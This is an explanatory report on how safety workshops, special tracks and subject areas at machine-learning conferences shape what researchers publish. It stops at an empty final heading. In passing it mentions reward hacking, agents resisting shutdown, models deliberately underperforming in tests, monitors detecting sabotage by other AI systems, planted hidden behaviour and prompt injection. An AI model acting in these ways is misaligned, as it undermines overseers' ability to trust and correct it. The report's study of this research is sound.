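# Safety tracks and workshops at machine-learning conferences, and their effect on what researchers publish

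## How machine-learning conferences work and where safety research fits

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data. Its researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, including the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Authors submit full papers, other researchers review them, and each conference publishes the accepted papers in its proceedings. A growing share of those papers deals with AI safety, which broadly means research on keeping AI systems from doing harm. Volunteers run one-day safety workshops alongside the conferences, and the main programmes have subject areas that cover safety. AAAI has also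 opened a separate track for papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Whether any of this changes what researchers work on depends first on what a conference paper is worth to the person who writes it.

### Why a conference paper counts

In most academic fields, careers depend on journal articles, but computer science favors conference papers. *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, a viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, describes refereed conferences as generally the most prestigious venues in the discipline, and notes that some colleagues would like deans to hire and promote based on journal publications instead. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which advises North American computing departments, told promotion committees as early as 1999 that the field prefers conference publication, in its memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and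 Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. The association's current advice, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), ranks conference papers "on par with or preferred to journals" and mentions acceptance rates below 20%.

*Submit to journals*, an essay on publishing in machine learning, suggests that researchers choose conferences because they think journals are slower for the same impact and because they want the social side of a conference. It adds that some younger researchers may never have heard of the journals. Conferences are not clearly faster, though. The essay reports that NeurIPS took seven months in 2018 from submission to the conference itself, while the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* claimed to decide within two to three. Most researchers can also circulate a result quickly without a conference by posting it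 on the preprint server arXiv. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Bengio, then a member of ICLR's board and NeurIPS's advisory board, credits arXiv with greatly accelerating the spread of findings. The remaining reasons to choose a conference are the meeting itself and the credential of an accepted paper.

Conference organisers openly acknowledge that publication serves as a credential. In a post on submission rules for 2027, ICLR's organisers list helping institutions allocate "jobs, tenure, grant money, compute" among the purposes of peer review. They write that a paper's real impact may take years to show, and that publication gives institutions a signal of quality in the meantime. Departments use publication this way. Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* treat conferences as the typical premier venue for computer science research, and the department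 sends the CRA's memo to the college's tenure committee to explain why.

The stakes are probably highest for doctoral students. *Why we should turn to journals* argues against relying on conferences but concedes that students' need for jobs and grants is arguably the strongest reason to keep submitting to them. Amato and colleagues point out that in some areas of computing a whole PhD yields two or three papers, so one acceptance can be a third or half of a graduate's output. A later memo from the CRA, which had interviewed more than 75 heads of academic and industry units, advises employers to look at a small number of high-quality contributions rather than totals, according to the Computing Community Consortium's summary. This testimony and advice establishes that committees look at conference papers, but not how much one more paper improves anyone's chance of a job.

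A researcher choosing between a safety project and, say, a project on faster training can expect some career reward from each. The *publication incentive* is the difference between these rewards, minus the extra effort of working on the less familiar topic. An accepted main-track paper is about equally valuable as a credential whatever its topic, so the incentive depends largely on the odds of acceptance and how long the work takes.

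### One paper through the main track

The main track is the conference's refereed programme. Suppose a doctoral student has a method for spotting false answers by looking at a language model's internal activations, and submits a paper on it to ICLR 2026.

A safety researcher submitting to ICLR sends an abstract by 19 September 2025 and nine pages of main text five days later, both without her name. She also picks a subject area, which helps the chairs find reviewers. ICLR's *Call for Papers* lists twenty topics, and safety shares one of them with fairness and privacy under "societal considerations". Her paper could go there or under the interpretation of learned representations, and perhaps under datasets and benchmarks if she has built a test set. She doesn't have to file it as safety, and reviewers from different areas may want different things from the same experiment.

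The conference's software then assigns three reviewers. An area chair, the senior reviewer responsible for the paper, can replace up to two of them and has to add a fourth by hand, according to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs. Neither the reviewers nor the area chair knows who wrote the paper. On 11 November the reviews appear on the website OpenReview, where anyone can read them. The student has until 3 December to answer the reviews and revise her paper, according to ICLR's author guide. Any logged-in reader can join the discussion under their own name.

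After that the discussion becomes private. The area chair weighs the reviews and the student's answers, recommends acceptance or rejection, and explains why in a short text called the meta-review. Senior area chairs compare the recommendations of the area chairs they supervise, so that none is much stricter than the others, and take borderline papers to the programme chairs. The student gets the decision in late January. If the paper is rejected, she can submit it elsewhere, but the rejected version stays online with its reviews and now shows her name.

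The 2026 round departed from this process after someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview during the discussion period and released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR reports that the organisers reset all scores to what they were before the authors replied, reassigned the area chairs, and asked the new chairs to judge where the discussion would have led.

Other conferences differ in the details. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors respond to reviews but not upload a revised paper, and it publishes a rejected paper's reviews only if its authors agree. Area chairs have much the same influence. In *Refining the Review Cycle*, a post announcing changes to the role, NeurIPS told its area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program".

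ICLR's organisers say that reviewers judge correctness and significance, and they call significance "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's shared taste in problems. So two reviewers can agree that the student's experiment is sound and still disagree on whether detecting false answers is an important problem. Reviewers could reject a correct safety paper because they find worries about advanced AI speculative, or accept a dull one because they find those worries urgent. A track or subject area that changes who reviews a safety paper can therefore change its chances of acceptance, even if the formal standard stays the same.

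ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) reports 19,525 submissions and 5,357 accepted papers, an acceptance rate of 27%. A year earlier the rate was 32%, from 11,603 submissions. The 2026 rate is based on all valid submissions, including 5,042 that their authors withdrew and 779 that the organisers rejected for breaking rules. Of the 13,763 papers that stayed in until a decision, about 39% were accepted. Submissions grew by 68% in one year and acceptances by 45%. When the main track becomes harder to get into, any separate track or workshop with its own reviewers becomes more attractive, including to people with no particular interest in its subject.

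### Workshop, special track, subject area

Safety work can enter a conference by three routes, which differ in who referees a paper and whether it is *archival*. An archival paper is formally published, and its authors cannot publish it again at another conference or in a journal. A non-archival paper can still be published elsewhere.

| Place | Who reviews | Archival? | Career credit |
|---|---|---|---|
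| Workshop: a one-day meeting on one topic, run by volunteers | Reviewers whom the organisers recruit | Usually no | Little |
| Special track: a separate stream with its own call, chairs and criteria | The track's own reviewers and chairs | Yes | Close to a main-track paper |
| Subject area: a topic label within the main track | The main track's reviewers and area chairs | Yes | Full |

Workshops vary widely in how they review submissions. At ICLR 2026, the workshop *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* took papers of four or nine pages and used double-blind review, much as the main track does. The AI for Peace Workshop, also at ICLR, checked some submissions only for eligibility and relevance. Both workshops were non-archival, and ICLR and NeurIPS allow papers already presented at such workshops to be submitted to their main tracks. The student could therefore take an early version of her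 paper to a safety workshop in spring, collect comments, and submit the full version in autumn. The workshop is worth attending because it takes little extra work, but that is a poor reason to change her research plans.

The last column of the table is partly inference, because nobody publishes a list of how much each kind of publication counts. The closest official equivalent is an ICLR rule. For 2027, ICLR requires most submissions to have an author who is qualified to review, and a researcher qualifies with one accepted paper at a listed conference or journal. The list includes ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, with no stated distinction between the main track and special tracks. It does not include workshops or the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, the main venue for research on discrimination by AI systems. If a team's members have published only at workshops, ICLR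 counts them as newcomers and allows each of them one submission without a qualified co-author. Someone who has worked on safety for years but published only workshop papers and blog posts faces the same limit as a first-year student. Hiring committees may judge such work differently, but they are probably not much more generous.

### Two meanings of safety

In the narrow sense, safety research covers misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its designers did not intend) and severe harm from advanced systems, such as people losing control of them or using them to make weapons. The broad sense also includes privacy, fairness, reliability, and robustness to unusual or hostile inputs. For example, a method for training a hospital's model without exposing patient records is safety research only in the broad sense.

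The share of papers counted as safety research depends heavily on how safety is defined. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Silva deliberately defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and classed discrimination and privacy as ethics and the robustness of narrow models as reliability. In 2025, safety made up 6.4% of accepted papers and ethics about 6%. Counting both as safety would roughly double the share to about 12%, even without the reliability papers. Silva calls the definitions a design choice and reports that another classification of overlapping conferences produced a wider safety class because it included robustness and explainability.

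Conferences also use "safety" in different senses. ICLR's call for 2027 still groups safety with fairness and privacy, whereas AAAI's track is about alignment. A conference could therefore double its submissions on safety in the broad sense without gaining any papers on misalignment, and someone who cares mainly about loss of control would be right to count that as no effect.

### What a venue might change

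If a conference opens a safety track and the number of safety papers in its proceedings goes up, the increase could have at least three explanations.

The first possibility is more attention to existing work. The student had already written her paper and would have left it on arXiv. Now it has reviewers, a poster and readers, but the research is unchanged. The added attention has some value because other people may build on the paper, but it isn't the same as getting new work done.

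The second is *topic switching*, where a researcher who would have spent the year on faster training works on detecting false answers instead, because the track made that a reasonable career move. Supporters of safety venues presumably hope for this most, and it is also the hardest to demonstrate.

The third is *relabelling*. A researcher still does the project on faster training or image classifiers, but writes a new title and introduction that present it as safety research. This raises the count of safety papers without changing the research. Relabelling may be honest, because much of machine learning has some bearing on safety, and a track with a lower bar or a friendlier audience gives authors a reason to mention the connection.

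The first pass of Silva's study kept 3,172 papers as possible safety research. On a second reading, a language model scored how central safety was to each abstract, and Silva dropped the 990 papers, almost a third, in which it was only a side note, leaving 2,182. The 990 are not a reliable count of relabelled papers. The first pass was deliberately lenient, so many of them were simply borderline, and a second language model's scores agreed only moderately with the first's after Silva corrected for chance. The filter also misses the cases that matter most, because an author who relabels well writes an abstract in which safety is the main goal, and the model was given only titles and abstracts.

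Counting papers can't show whether researchers switched to safety or relabelled the work they were already doing, because that depends on what they would have written without the track. An author's earlier publications provide some evidence. If someone with ten papers on image compression publishes an eleventh with the same methods and "safety" in the title, they probably relabelled their work. If both the methods and the question are new, they probably switched.

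## Safety workshops: their history, how they are chosen and how their papers are reviewed

Researchers concerned about AI safety have run workshops at machine-learning conferences since at least 2016, and some of their backers hoped to change what other people published. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, co-sponsored one at NeurIPS that year. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, a short account of the event, argues that regular workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". It reports 29 papers and credits the workshop with encouraging leading AI researchers to publish on safety. If that is right, the workshop led some researchers to switch topics. But CSER isn't a neutral judge of a workshop it sponsored, and it doesn't say what the contributors would have written otherwise.

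The calls for papers are more informative, because they show whom the organisers were trying to attract.

### From reliability to alignment

The earliest of these calls, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), was for a workshop at ICML that June and doesn't use the word "safety". Steinhardt asked how anyone can be confident that a system that has worked well will keep working when its inputs are new or come from an adversary. His examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants. He wanted papers on robustness (coping with unfamiliar or hostile inputs), adaptation (noticing that the environment has changed and adjusting to it) and monitoring (letting people judge whether a system still works, and step in if it doesn't).

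Two of this workshop's six organisers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with controlling AI systems smarter than people, and the call for papers mentions keeping AI "robust and beneficial in the long run". But the language about reliability made it easy for outsiders to join, and a statistician could have submitted a paper without holding any view about advanced AI. This makes the workshop's effect on research hard to judge, because someone already working on unfamiliar inputs could take part without changing their work.

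The workshop moved to NeurIPS that winter. NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists a fourth aspect, awareness, which means detecting that a change has occurred or that a model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy. The organisers also asked how to deploy autonomous systems at a scale where human monitoring is difficult or impossible. The workshop returned to ICML in 2017. According to ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, it covered robustness, awareness and adaptation, and also sought people from game theory and cognitive science.

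In December 2017 Jacob Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud, three of the organisers of the 2016 NeurIPS workshop, joined two others to run *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* at NeurIPS. The workshop started from the idea that an autonomous agent has to share the objectives of the people it affects. One of its examples was reward hacking, where a system trained to maximise a score gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Reliability had been the whole subject of the 2016 workshop, but this one treated it as one part of alignment. The organisers asked for work on learning complicated human preferences, on reliable engineering, and on users who make mistakes or give incomplete instructions.

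The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on that year's conference, describes the workshop as a more long-term version of its predecessor. Its author, who attended, had the impression that near-term safety had become mainstream and that long-term safety was slowly getting there. The report also recounts a talk that helps explain why near-term and long-term safety researchers could attend the same workshop. Ian Goodfellow argued that *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to fool a model, matter for alignment too. An advanced agent trying to maximise a learned reward might come across situations that the reward function scores far too highly, much as an attacker finds an image that a classifier mislabels. If he was right, people who studied attacks on image classifiers were already contributing to alignment.

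The ICLR 2019 workshop on safe machine learning had a very broad call for papers. ICLR's *SafeML2019* divides the field into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness, and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). Specification includes fairness and reward hacking, while assurance includes privacy and the problem of building agents that don't resist being switched off. Krakovna, one of the organisers, writes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) that a main goal was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety.

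About 100 people attended, and the organisers accepted 35 papers. The call listed eleven topics, but fourteen of the papers were on adversarial examples. Five were on interpretability, five on long-term safety or value alignment, and the other eleven on topics such as safe exploration, fairness and verification. Krakovna attributes the imbalance to the submissions, since half of the near-term ones were about adversarial examples. The most likely reason is that many researchers were already working on adversarial examples, which would mean that the workshop reflected the field's interests more than it shaped them.

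The five long-term papers may have benefited more from the workshop. In one, David Krueger and colleagues showed how a learning system can acquire an incentive to change the problem it faces. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early, because a tired owner is easier to predict. Researchers doing this kind of work had few obvious places to present it at a conference in 2019, though the report doesn't show whether the workshop prompted the work.

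The organisers also held a panel on overlaps between near-term and long-term research. Panellists repeated the argument that reward hacking resembles an adversarial attack, but someone cautioned that solutions might not carry over even between similar-looking problems. If so, the fourteen papers on adversarial examples contributed less to long-term safety than their number suggests, and almost every other count of safety papers is open to the same doubt.

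### The safety engineers

A separate series of workshops grew out of safety engineering, the discipline that certifies aircraft and industrial plants. SafeAI met at AAAI in January 2019, with organisers from universities, the defence company Lockheed Martin and the French research institute CEA LIST. They asked for papers on standards, certification and the continuous testing of AI systems, and also on reward hacking, the safety of artificial general intelligence, and corrigibility (accepting correction from people).

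Four of SafeAI's five organisers also helped run a sister workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). IJCAI-ECAI's *AISafety 2022* lists nearly the same topics as SafeAI. Its publishing arrangements differ from those of most workshops at machine-learning conferences. The organisers published proceedings and planned a special issue of a journal, so authors got a citable publication. They also welcomed papers that the main conference had rejected and invited authors to include the old reviews. This gave authors a second chance to publish finished work, but didn't require anyone to start something new.

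The 2021 ICLR workshop *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* covered attacks and defences as well as constraints that a safe system must satisfy, such as a self-driving car not hitting pedestrians. By then, conferences had used the word "safety" for work on reliability, alignment, certification and security. None of the calls for papers from 2016 to 2021 mentioned human extinction.

### The NeurIPS 2022 workshop and its prizes

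The organisers of the 2022 workshop on machine learning safety described it as, to their knowledge, the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Three of the five organisers had run earlier safety workshops: Steinhardt in 2016 and 2017, Victoria Krakovna in 2019 and Dawn Song in 2021. The other two were Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini.

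NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* sets out four research areas:

- Robustness is designing systems to be reliable when they face adversaries or highly unusual situations.
- Monitoring is detecting anomalies and malicious use, and finding out what a model can do that nobody intended.
- Alignment is building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
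- Systemic safety is using machine learning against wider risks in how people handle AI, for instance by defending against cyberattacks or helping public servants make better decisions.

The claim to be first is plausible if taken literally, although the 2017 workshop had already spent a day on agents with the wrong goals. The description on the conference's site doesn't mention extinction either. It refers to "long-term and long-tail safety risks", and the emphasis on existential risk came mostly through the money.

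The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, an unusual amount for a workshop. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, $50,000 would go to the best papers and $50,000 to papers that discussed their relevance to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. To win one of the second set of prizes, authors had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies for reducing them. At SafeAI in the same year, the reviewers shortlisted the highest-scoring papers, the chairs voted, and the winners received a certificate, according to SafeAI's *Best Paper Award*.

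The second $50,000 rewarded explanations of why a paper's topic matters for advanced AI. Someone with a finished paper on detecting unusual inputs could compete by adding such a discussion, with no further experiments. Taken alone, this encourages researchers to relabel existing work. The organisers may also have hoped that researchers who had to read the arguments about extinction might find them convincing and choose a different project next time. Testing whether this happened would require following the entrants for several years.

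The timetable also left little time for new research. NeurIPS told organisers on 3 July 2022 whether it had accepted their workshops, and submissions to this one were due on 30 September. Thirteen weeks is enough for a small experiment, but most of the submitted projects had probably begun before the workshop existed.

The newsletter doesn't name who paid for the workshop's prizes. The same issue also advertises other money for safety work: $50,000 for detecting hidden behaviour planted in neural networks, $250,000 for finding tasks on which language models get worse as they grow, and $625,000 for improving automated forecasts of world events. If safety papers became more common the following year, it would therefore be very hard to credit this workshop with the change.

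The programme lists 133 posters but not the number of submissions. About 30 of the titles contain "adversarial" or "adversarially", while only five contain "alignment", "misalignment" or "aligning". That comparison is a little unfair, because papers on alignment often use other words, such as "reward" or "side effects". Judging by titles, about 20 of the 133 deal with giving AI systems the right goals. That is about 15%, almost the same share as at ICLR in 2019 (five of 35), despite the prizes and the new emphasis on existential risk.

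The four areas were broad enough to include posters on estimating the effects of treatments, recognising rare classes of images and anomalies in particle accelerators. None of these titles refers to safety, and their authors would probably have done the same research without the workshop. Other papers on the programme are harder to imagine elsewhere. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate between AI systems was a well-known proposal for supervising them, so the negative result was worth knowing, and negative results are usually difficult to publish.

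The meeting took place online on 9 December and lasted seven hours, the most that NeurIPS allowed a virtual workshop. It included two 45-minute poster sessions. Anyone who tried to see all 133 posters had about 40 seconds for each, so the typical author can't have received much attention.

The one best-paper award on record went to a paper by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, according to University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. The paper is about side effects, the unintended damage that an agent does while completing a task. Its method penalises the agent according to how much it disturbs its surroundings, while still letting it finish the task. Skalse's name is on four of the workshop's posters and Abate's on five, including work on how a system can misread human preferences. The winners were already committed to safety, so the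 award may have helped them to continue, but it did not attract them to the field.

### How a conference picks its workshops

Organisers have to compete for a workshop slot at NeurIPS or ICLR, and the selection rules limit how many safety workshops there can be.

Suppose the supervisor of the doctoral student from the earlier example wants to run a workshop on detecting false answers from language models. According to ICLR's 2026 *Call for Workshops*, she could apply between 8 September and 10 October 2025. She would hear the result on 1 December and hold the workshop in late April. The call mentions safety once, together with fairness, privacy and interpretability, in a list of possible topics.

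In 2022 NeurIPS asked workshop applicants for up to three pages on the workshop and two on its organisers. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) told applicants to list their speakers and say which had agreed to come, estimate the audience, and describe what they had done to include a diverse range of people. Applicants also had to say which problems they hoped to solve or advance, and how the workshop would help. Few other documents in the process prompt organisers to think about the effect on research. But this part of the proposal covered only their plans, and nobody had to report afterwards whether the workshop had worked.

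Other researchers then review the proposals. At ICLR 2026, 74 reviewers wrote 417 reviews, at least three for each proposal (ICLR). They first checked that proposals met fixed requirements, such as following rules on conflicts of interest and including a place for short papers. The workshop chairs then compared the highest-ranked proposals and tried to avoid repeating topics, speakers and organisers across the programme. NeurIPS had more trouble finding reviewers, and recruited 353 after inviting 1,021 people (NeurIPS, 2026). Each proposal had at least two reviewers. Another reviewer or chair summarised their comments in a meta-review, which the workshop chairs considered alongside the need for balance.

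Both conferences turn most teams away:

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 477 | 151 |
| Valid proposals | 454 | 135 |
| Accepted | 102 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 22% | 30% |
| Reviews for each proposal | At least 2 | At least 3 |

ICLR's acceptance rate for workshop proposals was close to its 27% rate for main-track papers that year. Getting a workshop approved is therefore about as hard as publishing a paper, though presenting at a workshop is much easier.

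The number of available rooms limits how many workshops a conference can accept. ICLR accepted 40 proposals because that was how many its venue in Rio de Janeiro could hold. NeurIPS spread its 2026 workshops over three cities, and the acceptance rate ranged from 21.5% in Sydney to 25.4% in Paris because the cities had different numbers of applicants and rooms. More interest in safety would not add rooms, so any additional safety workshop would have to replace one on another subject.

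The chairs' wish for a balanced programme makes that harder. NeurIPS aimed for a balance among research areas, applications and theory, and acknowledges that this made some areas more competitive than others. The 2022 rule was stricter. Sedghi and colleagues explained to applicants that the chairs chose only one proposal when several strong ones covered similar topics. Under a rule like this, two good proposals for a general safety workshop compete mainly with each other. The obvious response is to propose a more specialised workshop, such as one on the security of language models or the interpretation of agents' behaviour. That may partly explain why so few workshops in 2026 are about safety in general, although researchers' interests have become more specialised anyway.

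A workshop's past success doesn't guarantee that it will be accepted again. The 2022 guidance says that belonging to an existing series neither helps nor hinders a proposal, and warns organisers against relying on the popularity of earlier editions. This protects new topics, but it also means that a student can't plan a year's work around next year's safety workshop, because nobody knows whether there will be one.

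For 2026, NeurIPS introduced a maximum of eight organisers per workshop and two proposals per person. ICLR's *Call for Workshops* for 2027 sets the same limits and counts advisers and student volunteers towards the eight. ICLR also bars anyone from being a speaker or panellist on more than two proposals, and requires each team to nominate an experienced researcher to help review other teams' proposals. Safety workshops have relied on a small circle of organisers and speakers. Krueger, for example, helped organise the 2017 workshop, presented a paper at the 2019 one and gave an invited talk in 2022. The new limits could force such a circle to bring in other people or submit fewer proposals.

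The selection criteria do not favour safety over capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. On 26 April 2026 ICLR hosted *Agents in the Wild*, a workshop on the safety and security of AI agents, at the same time as one on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve their own code or training. The organisers of the self-improvement workshop wanted to work out how to make such systems both powerful and reliable. A 2025 workshop on another capabilities topic, world models, which help AI systems predict the results of their actions, had over 1,500 participants. Workshops may well draw researchers towards the subjects they cover, but those subjects include capabilities as well as safety.

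FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does research on AI safety, holds its Alignment Workshops alongside the conferences but outside their selection process, so the workshops don't have to compete for rooms, fit into a balanced programme or show that their topic differs from another workshop's. Researchers who have travelled to the conference can attend both. But a talk at an Alignment Workshop carries no endorsement from the conference, which probably matters little to an established professor and more to a student who needs to build a CV.

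### How a workshop picks its papers

Once a conference accepts a workshop, the organisers run their own review of submitted papers. *Agents in the Wild* is a good example because its organisers published their timetable and rules in some detail.

ICLR accepted the workshop on 1 December 2025. The organisers issued their call for papers on 11 January 2026 with a deadline of 5 February, so authors who first learned of the workshop from the call had 25 days to submit. As at NeurIPS in 2022, this is too short for most new projects. The workshop could still influence researchers who expected it to return, and NeurIPS has accepted a third edition for December 2026. But the first effect of a newly announced workshop must be on work that people have already done or nearly finished.

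ICLR's *Agents in the Wild* workshop (2026) let authors submit either a regular paper of ten pages or a short one of four. The short format was meant for people who don't usually take part in machine-learning conferences, and it could present a modest theoretical result, a follow-up experiment or a new perspective on existing work. Four pages on one experiment is a manageable start for someone new to safety research. ICLR has required its workshops to accept short papers since 2025, when it ended its separate track for them, and it earmarks their authors for possible help with travel costs.

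The organisers advertised for reviewers on 2 February, three days before the papers were due. Applicants needed to know the workshop's topics, but reviewing experience was "helpful" rather than required. The organisers offered awards for the best reviewers. Reviewers did not see the authors' names. Decisions were due by 1 March, 24 days after the deadline, whereas the main track takes about four months.

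People who volunteer to review for a workshop on agent safety presumably think the topic is important. This removes one risk of the main track, where reviewers may doubt whether a safety question is worth asking. But less experienced reviewers with three weeks to review are less likely to notice a flawed experiment or object that a paper's link to safety is weak.

Authors also risk very little by submitting. The workshop is non-archival and allows papers that are under review elsewhere or were recently accepted at another venue. The organisers publish accepted papers but keep rejected submissions and their reviews private, which ICLR's main track does not. This low risk may be enough to get someone to write up a side project on safety.

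Workshops have different policies on finished work. *Agents in the Wild* accepts it, while the Trustworthy AI Workshop at the same conference excluded papers that an archival venue had already accepted. In 2022 NeurIPS told all its workshop organisers to exclude work that had appeared at other machine-learning conferences, because it wanted workshops to discuss research in progress. The stricter policy makes a workshop's paper count slightly more meaningful, because it excludes research already in the literature.

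Neither workshop gives the number of submissions, so their acceptance rates can't be calculated. The Trustworthy AI Workshop lists 144 accepted papers, of which 20 had short talks and 124 had posters only. This one-day workshop accepted four times as many papers as the 2019 ICLR workshop. The list includes papers on whether AI monitors can detect sabotage by other AI systems, papers on models that deliberately underperform in tests, and one on traffic forecasting. Only six titles contain "adversarial", compared with about 30 of 133 at NeurIPS in 2022.

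A simple explanation for that change is that safety researchers study whatever systems are currently important, and calls for papers follow. The whole field turned from image classifiers to language models in those years. The organisers did ask for work on monitoring AI agents and on auditing the reasoning of language models, but the two workshops had different organisers and scopes, so the change is hard to attribute to those requests.

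### Counting the safety workshops of 2026

NeurIPS has published the titles of all 102 workshops for December 2026. Counting the ones about safety ought to be easy, but the answer depends almost entirely on the rule:

| Rule | Workshops | Share of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| The title contains "safety" | 2 | 2% |
| The title contains "safety", "security", "alignment", "trust" (including "trustworthy"), "interpretability" or "verification" | 13 | 13% |
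| The title contains any form of these words, such as "aligned" or "verifies" | 17 | 17% |

Only *Agents in the Wild* and a workshop on child safety match the strict rule. The latter presumably deals with protecting children from harm, not with losing control of AI systems, so only one title in 102 uses "safety" in something like the sense of the 2022 workshop. A reader relying on this count could conclude that safety has almost vanished from NeurIPS.

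That would be a mistake, because the strict rule misses workshops such as *Interpretability as a Science* and *Who Verifies the Agents?*. The student with a method for spotting false answers could reasonably send her paper to either. But the broader rules let in a workshop on secure quantum machine learning, one on trust in medical AI, and one on checking the findings of AI systems that do science. Including privacy, as the broad sense of safety does, would add three more. Judging by titles alone, perhaps six or seven of the 102 workshops would suit a paper on misalignment. That share is close to the 6.4% of accepted papers that Silva counted as safety in 2025, but the match may be a coincidence, since one figure counts workshops and the other counts papers.

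"Alignment" has become an especially unreliable keyword. In the 2017 call, it meant that an autonomous agent shares the objectives of the people around it. One workshop in ICLR's 2026 programme uses "preference-aligned" for models that generate images, video or protein molecules to suit a user's wishes. Another covers agents that keep learning while they operate, and treats self-improvement and alignment with human values as parts of one goal. Both uses are legitimate, and techniques developed for one may help with the other, but a growing number of workshops with "alignment" in their titles is weak evidence that more people are working on the problem that worried the organisers in 2017.

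The papers these workshops accept will be a better guide to what they cover than the workshops' titles. NeurIPS holds the workshops from 11 to 13 December 2026, so there are no reports yet of what people presented or how many attended.

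## Special tracks and subject areas for safety

Organizers of a safety workshop have to compete for a slot every year, and workshop papers do little for a researcher's career. A special track offers researchers more because the conference publishes its papers in the proceedings. AAAI opened one for safety research at its 2023 conference and replaced it with a track on alignment in 2025. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML have no equivalent, so safety papers there compete in the main track under whichever subject area their authors choose.

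Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped organise the early NeurIPS workshops of 2016 and 2017, has been one of the chairs of AAAI's alignment track every year. The workshops may have helped to produce the people who later ran a track, which a count of workshop papers would miss, though Hadfield-Menell might have become a chair anyway.

### From safe and robust AI to alignment

AAAI (2022) announced its Special Track on Safe and Robust AI in July 2022, five weeks before full papers were due. The chairs, who came from MIT, Carnegie Mellon and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wanted work on safe control, uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system stays within set limits). Most of their nine topics would have suited the 2016 reliability workshop, and none was about giving AI systems the right goals. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and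 Robust AI* required accepted papers to make a fundamental contribution and also apply to the complexity and uncertainty of the real world.

A year later, AAAI widened the track. Its *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* keeps the nine topics and adds fairness, interpretability and problems with generative AI, such as toxic output and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). The 2024 track therefore covered safety broadly, much as ICLR's subject area does.

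For 2025 AAAI changed the subject. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* has eight topics:

- value alignment and reward modelling
- scalable oversight, which means supervising systems as they become more capable
- robustness and security
- interpretability
- governance
- superintelligence
- evaluation
- participation, which means involving the people whom AI affects in choosing its values

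Of the five chairs, two worked at the AI company Anthropic and one was Yoshua Bengio. AAAI seems to have made the switch in a hurry, because its rule limiting submissions per author still used the older track's initials.

At least five papers in the 2025 track, under its new name, are about verifying neural networks or certifying controllers, and they would have fitted the 2023 call at least as well. But the track also published work that the 2023 chairs hadn't asked for, such as a game-theory model by Andrew Garber and colleagues of whether an AI system lets a person switch it off when neither can see the whole situation. That paper would have been hard to fit to the old requirement about real-world applications.

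### How the alignment track reviews a paper

Suppose the doctoral student with a method for spotting false answers wants to publish it at AAAI. She selects the alignment track when she submits, along with keywords such as "Interpretability" or "Scalable Oversight". Most of the procedure is the same as in the main track, but the alignment track has its own chairs and its own criteria. For the 2026 conference, AAAI (2025) told reviewers to consider four things:

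- **Relevance:** whether the paper addresses a central problem in developing safe AI systems that are aligned with human values.
- **Literature:** whether it places itself within alignment research and discusses earlier approaches.
- **Novelty:** whether it has a new method or brings a new analysis.
- **Evaluation:** whether the authors have tested the method enough to show that it helps to achieve or understand alignment.

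Main-track reviewers score papers on a different list of criteria: significance, novelty, soundness, clarity and relevance to the AAAI community, according to AAAI's 2027 call, *Main Technical Track*. AAAI also prefers main-track papers of interest beyond one subfield to those that make a small advance within one. That preference could count against a specialised paper on overseeing language models. The alignment track has no such rule, so the student wouldn't have to convince a computer-vision researcher that false answers are an important problem.

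To meet this criterion, a researcher would have to know the alignment literature. This is easy for someone who has worked on alignment for years, but a researcher who has worked on speeding up training might need weeks of reading before writing a credible introduction. The criterion makes it harder for researchers to switch to safety, and a safety track would most need to attract these newcomers if it is to produce new safety research. But a newcomer who has done the reading is less likely to repeat old work.

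AAAI doesn't transfer papers between the main track and the alignment track, so if alignment-track reviewers think the student's method is sound but has little to do with alignment, she has to wait for another conference. She can't enter both tracks either, because AAAI treats near-duplicate submissions as an ethics violation, with penalties that range from rejection to bans of several years. These rules should discourage authors from submitting to the alignment track if their work has only a slight connection with alignment.

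AAAI doesn't explain in its calls for papers how it finds reviewers for the alignment track. It requires all qualified authors to be available to review, so the pool presumably includes people who write alignment papers. But AAAI hasn't published how many reviewers of a typical alignment paper work on alignment themselves.

### What changed for 2027

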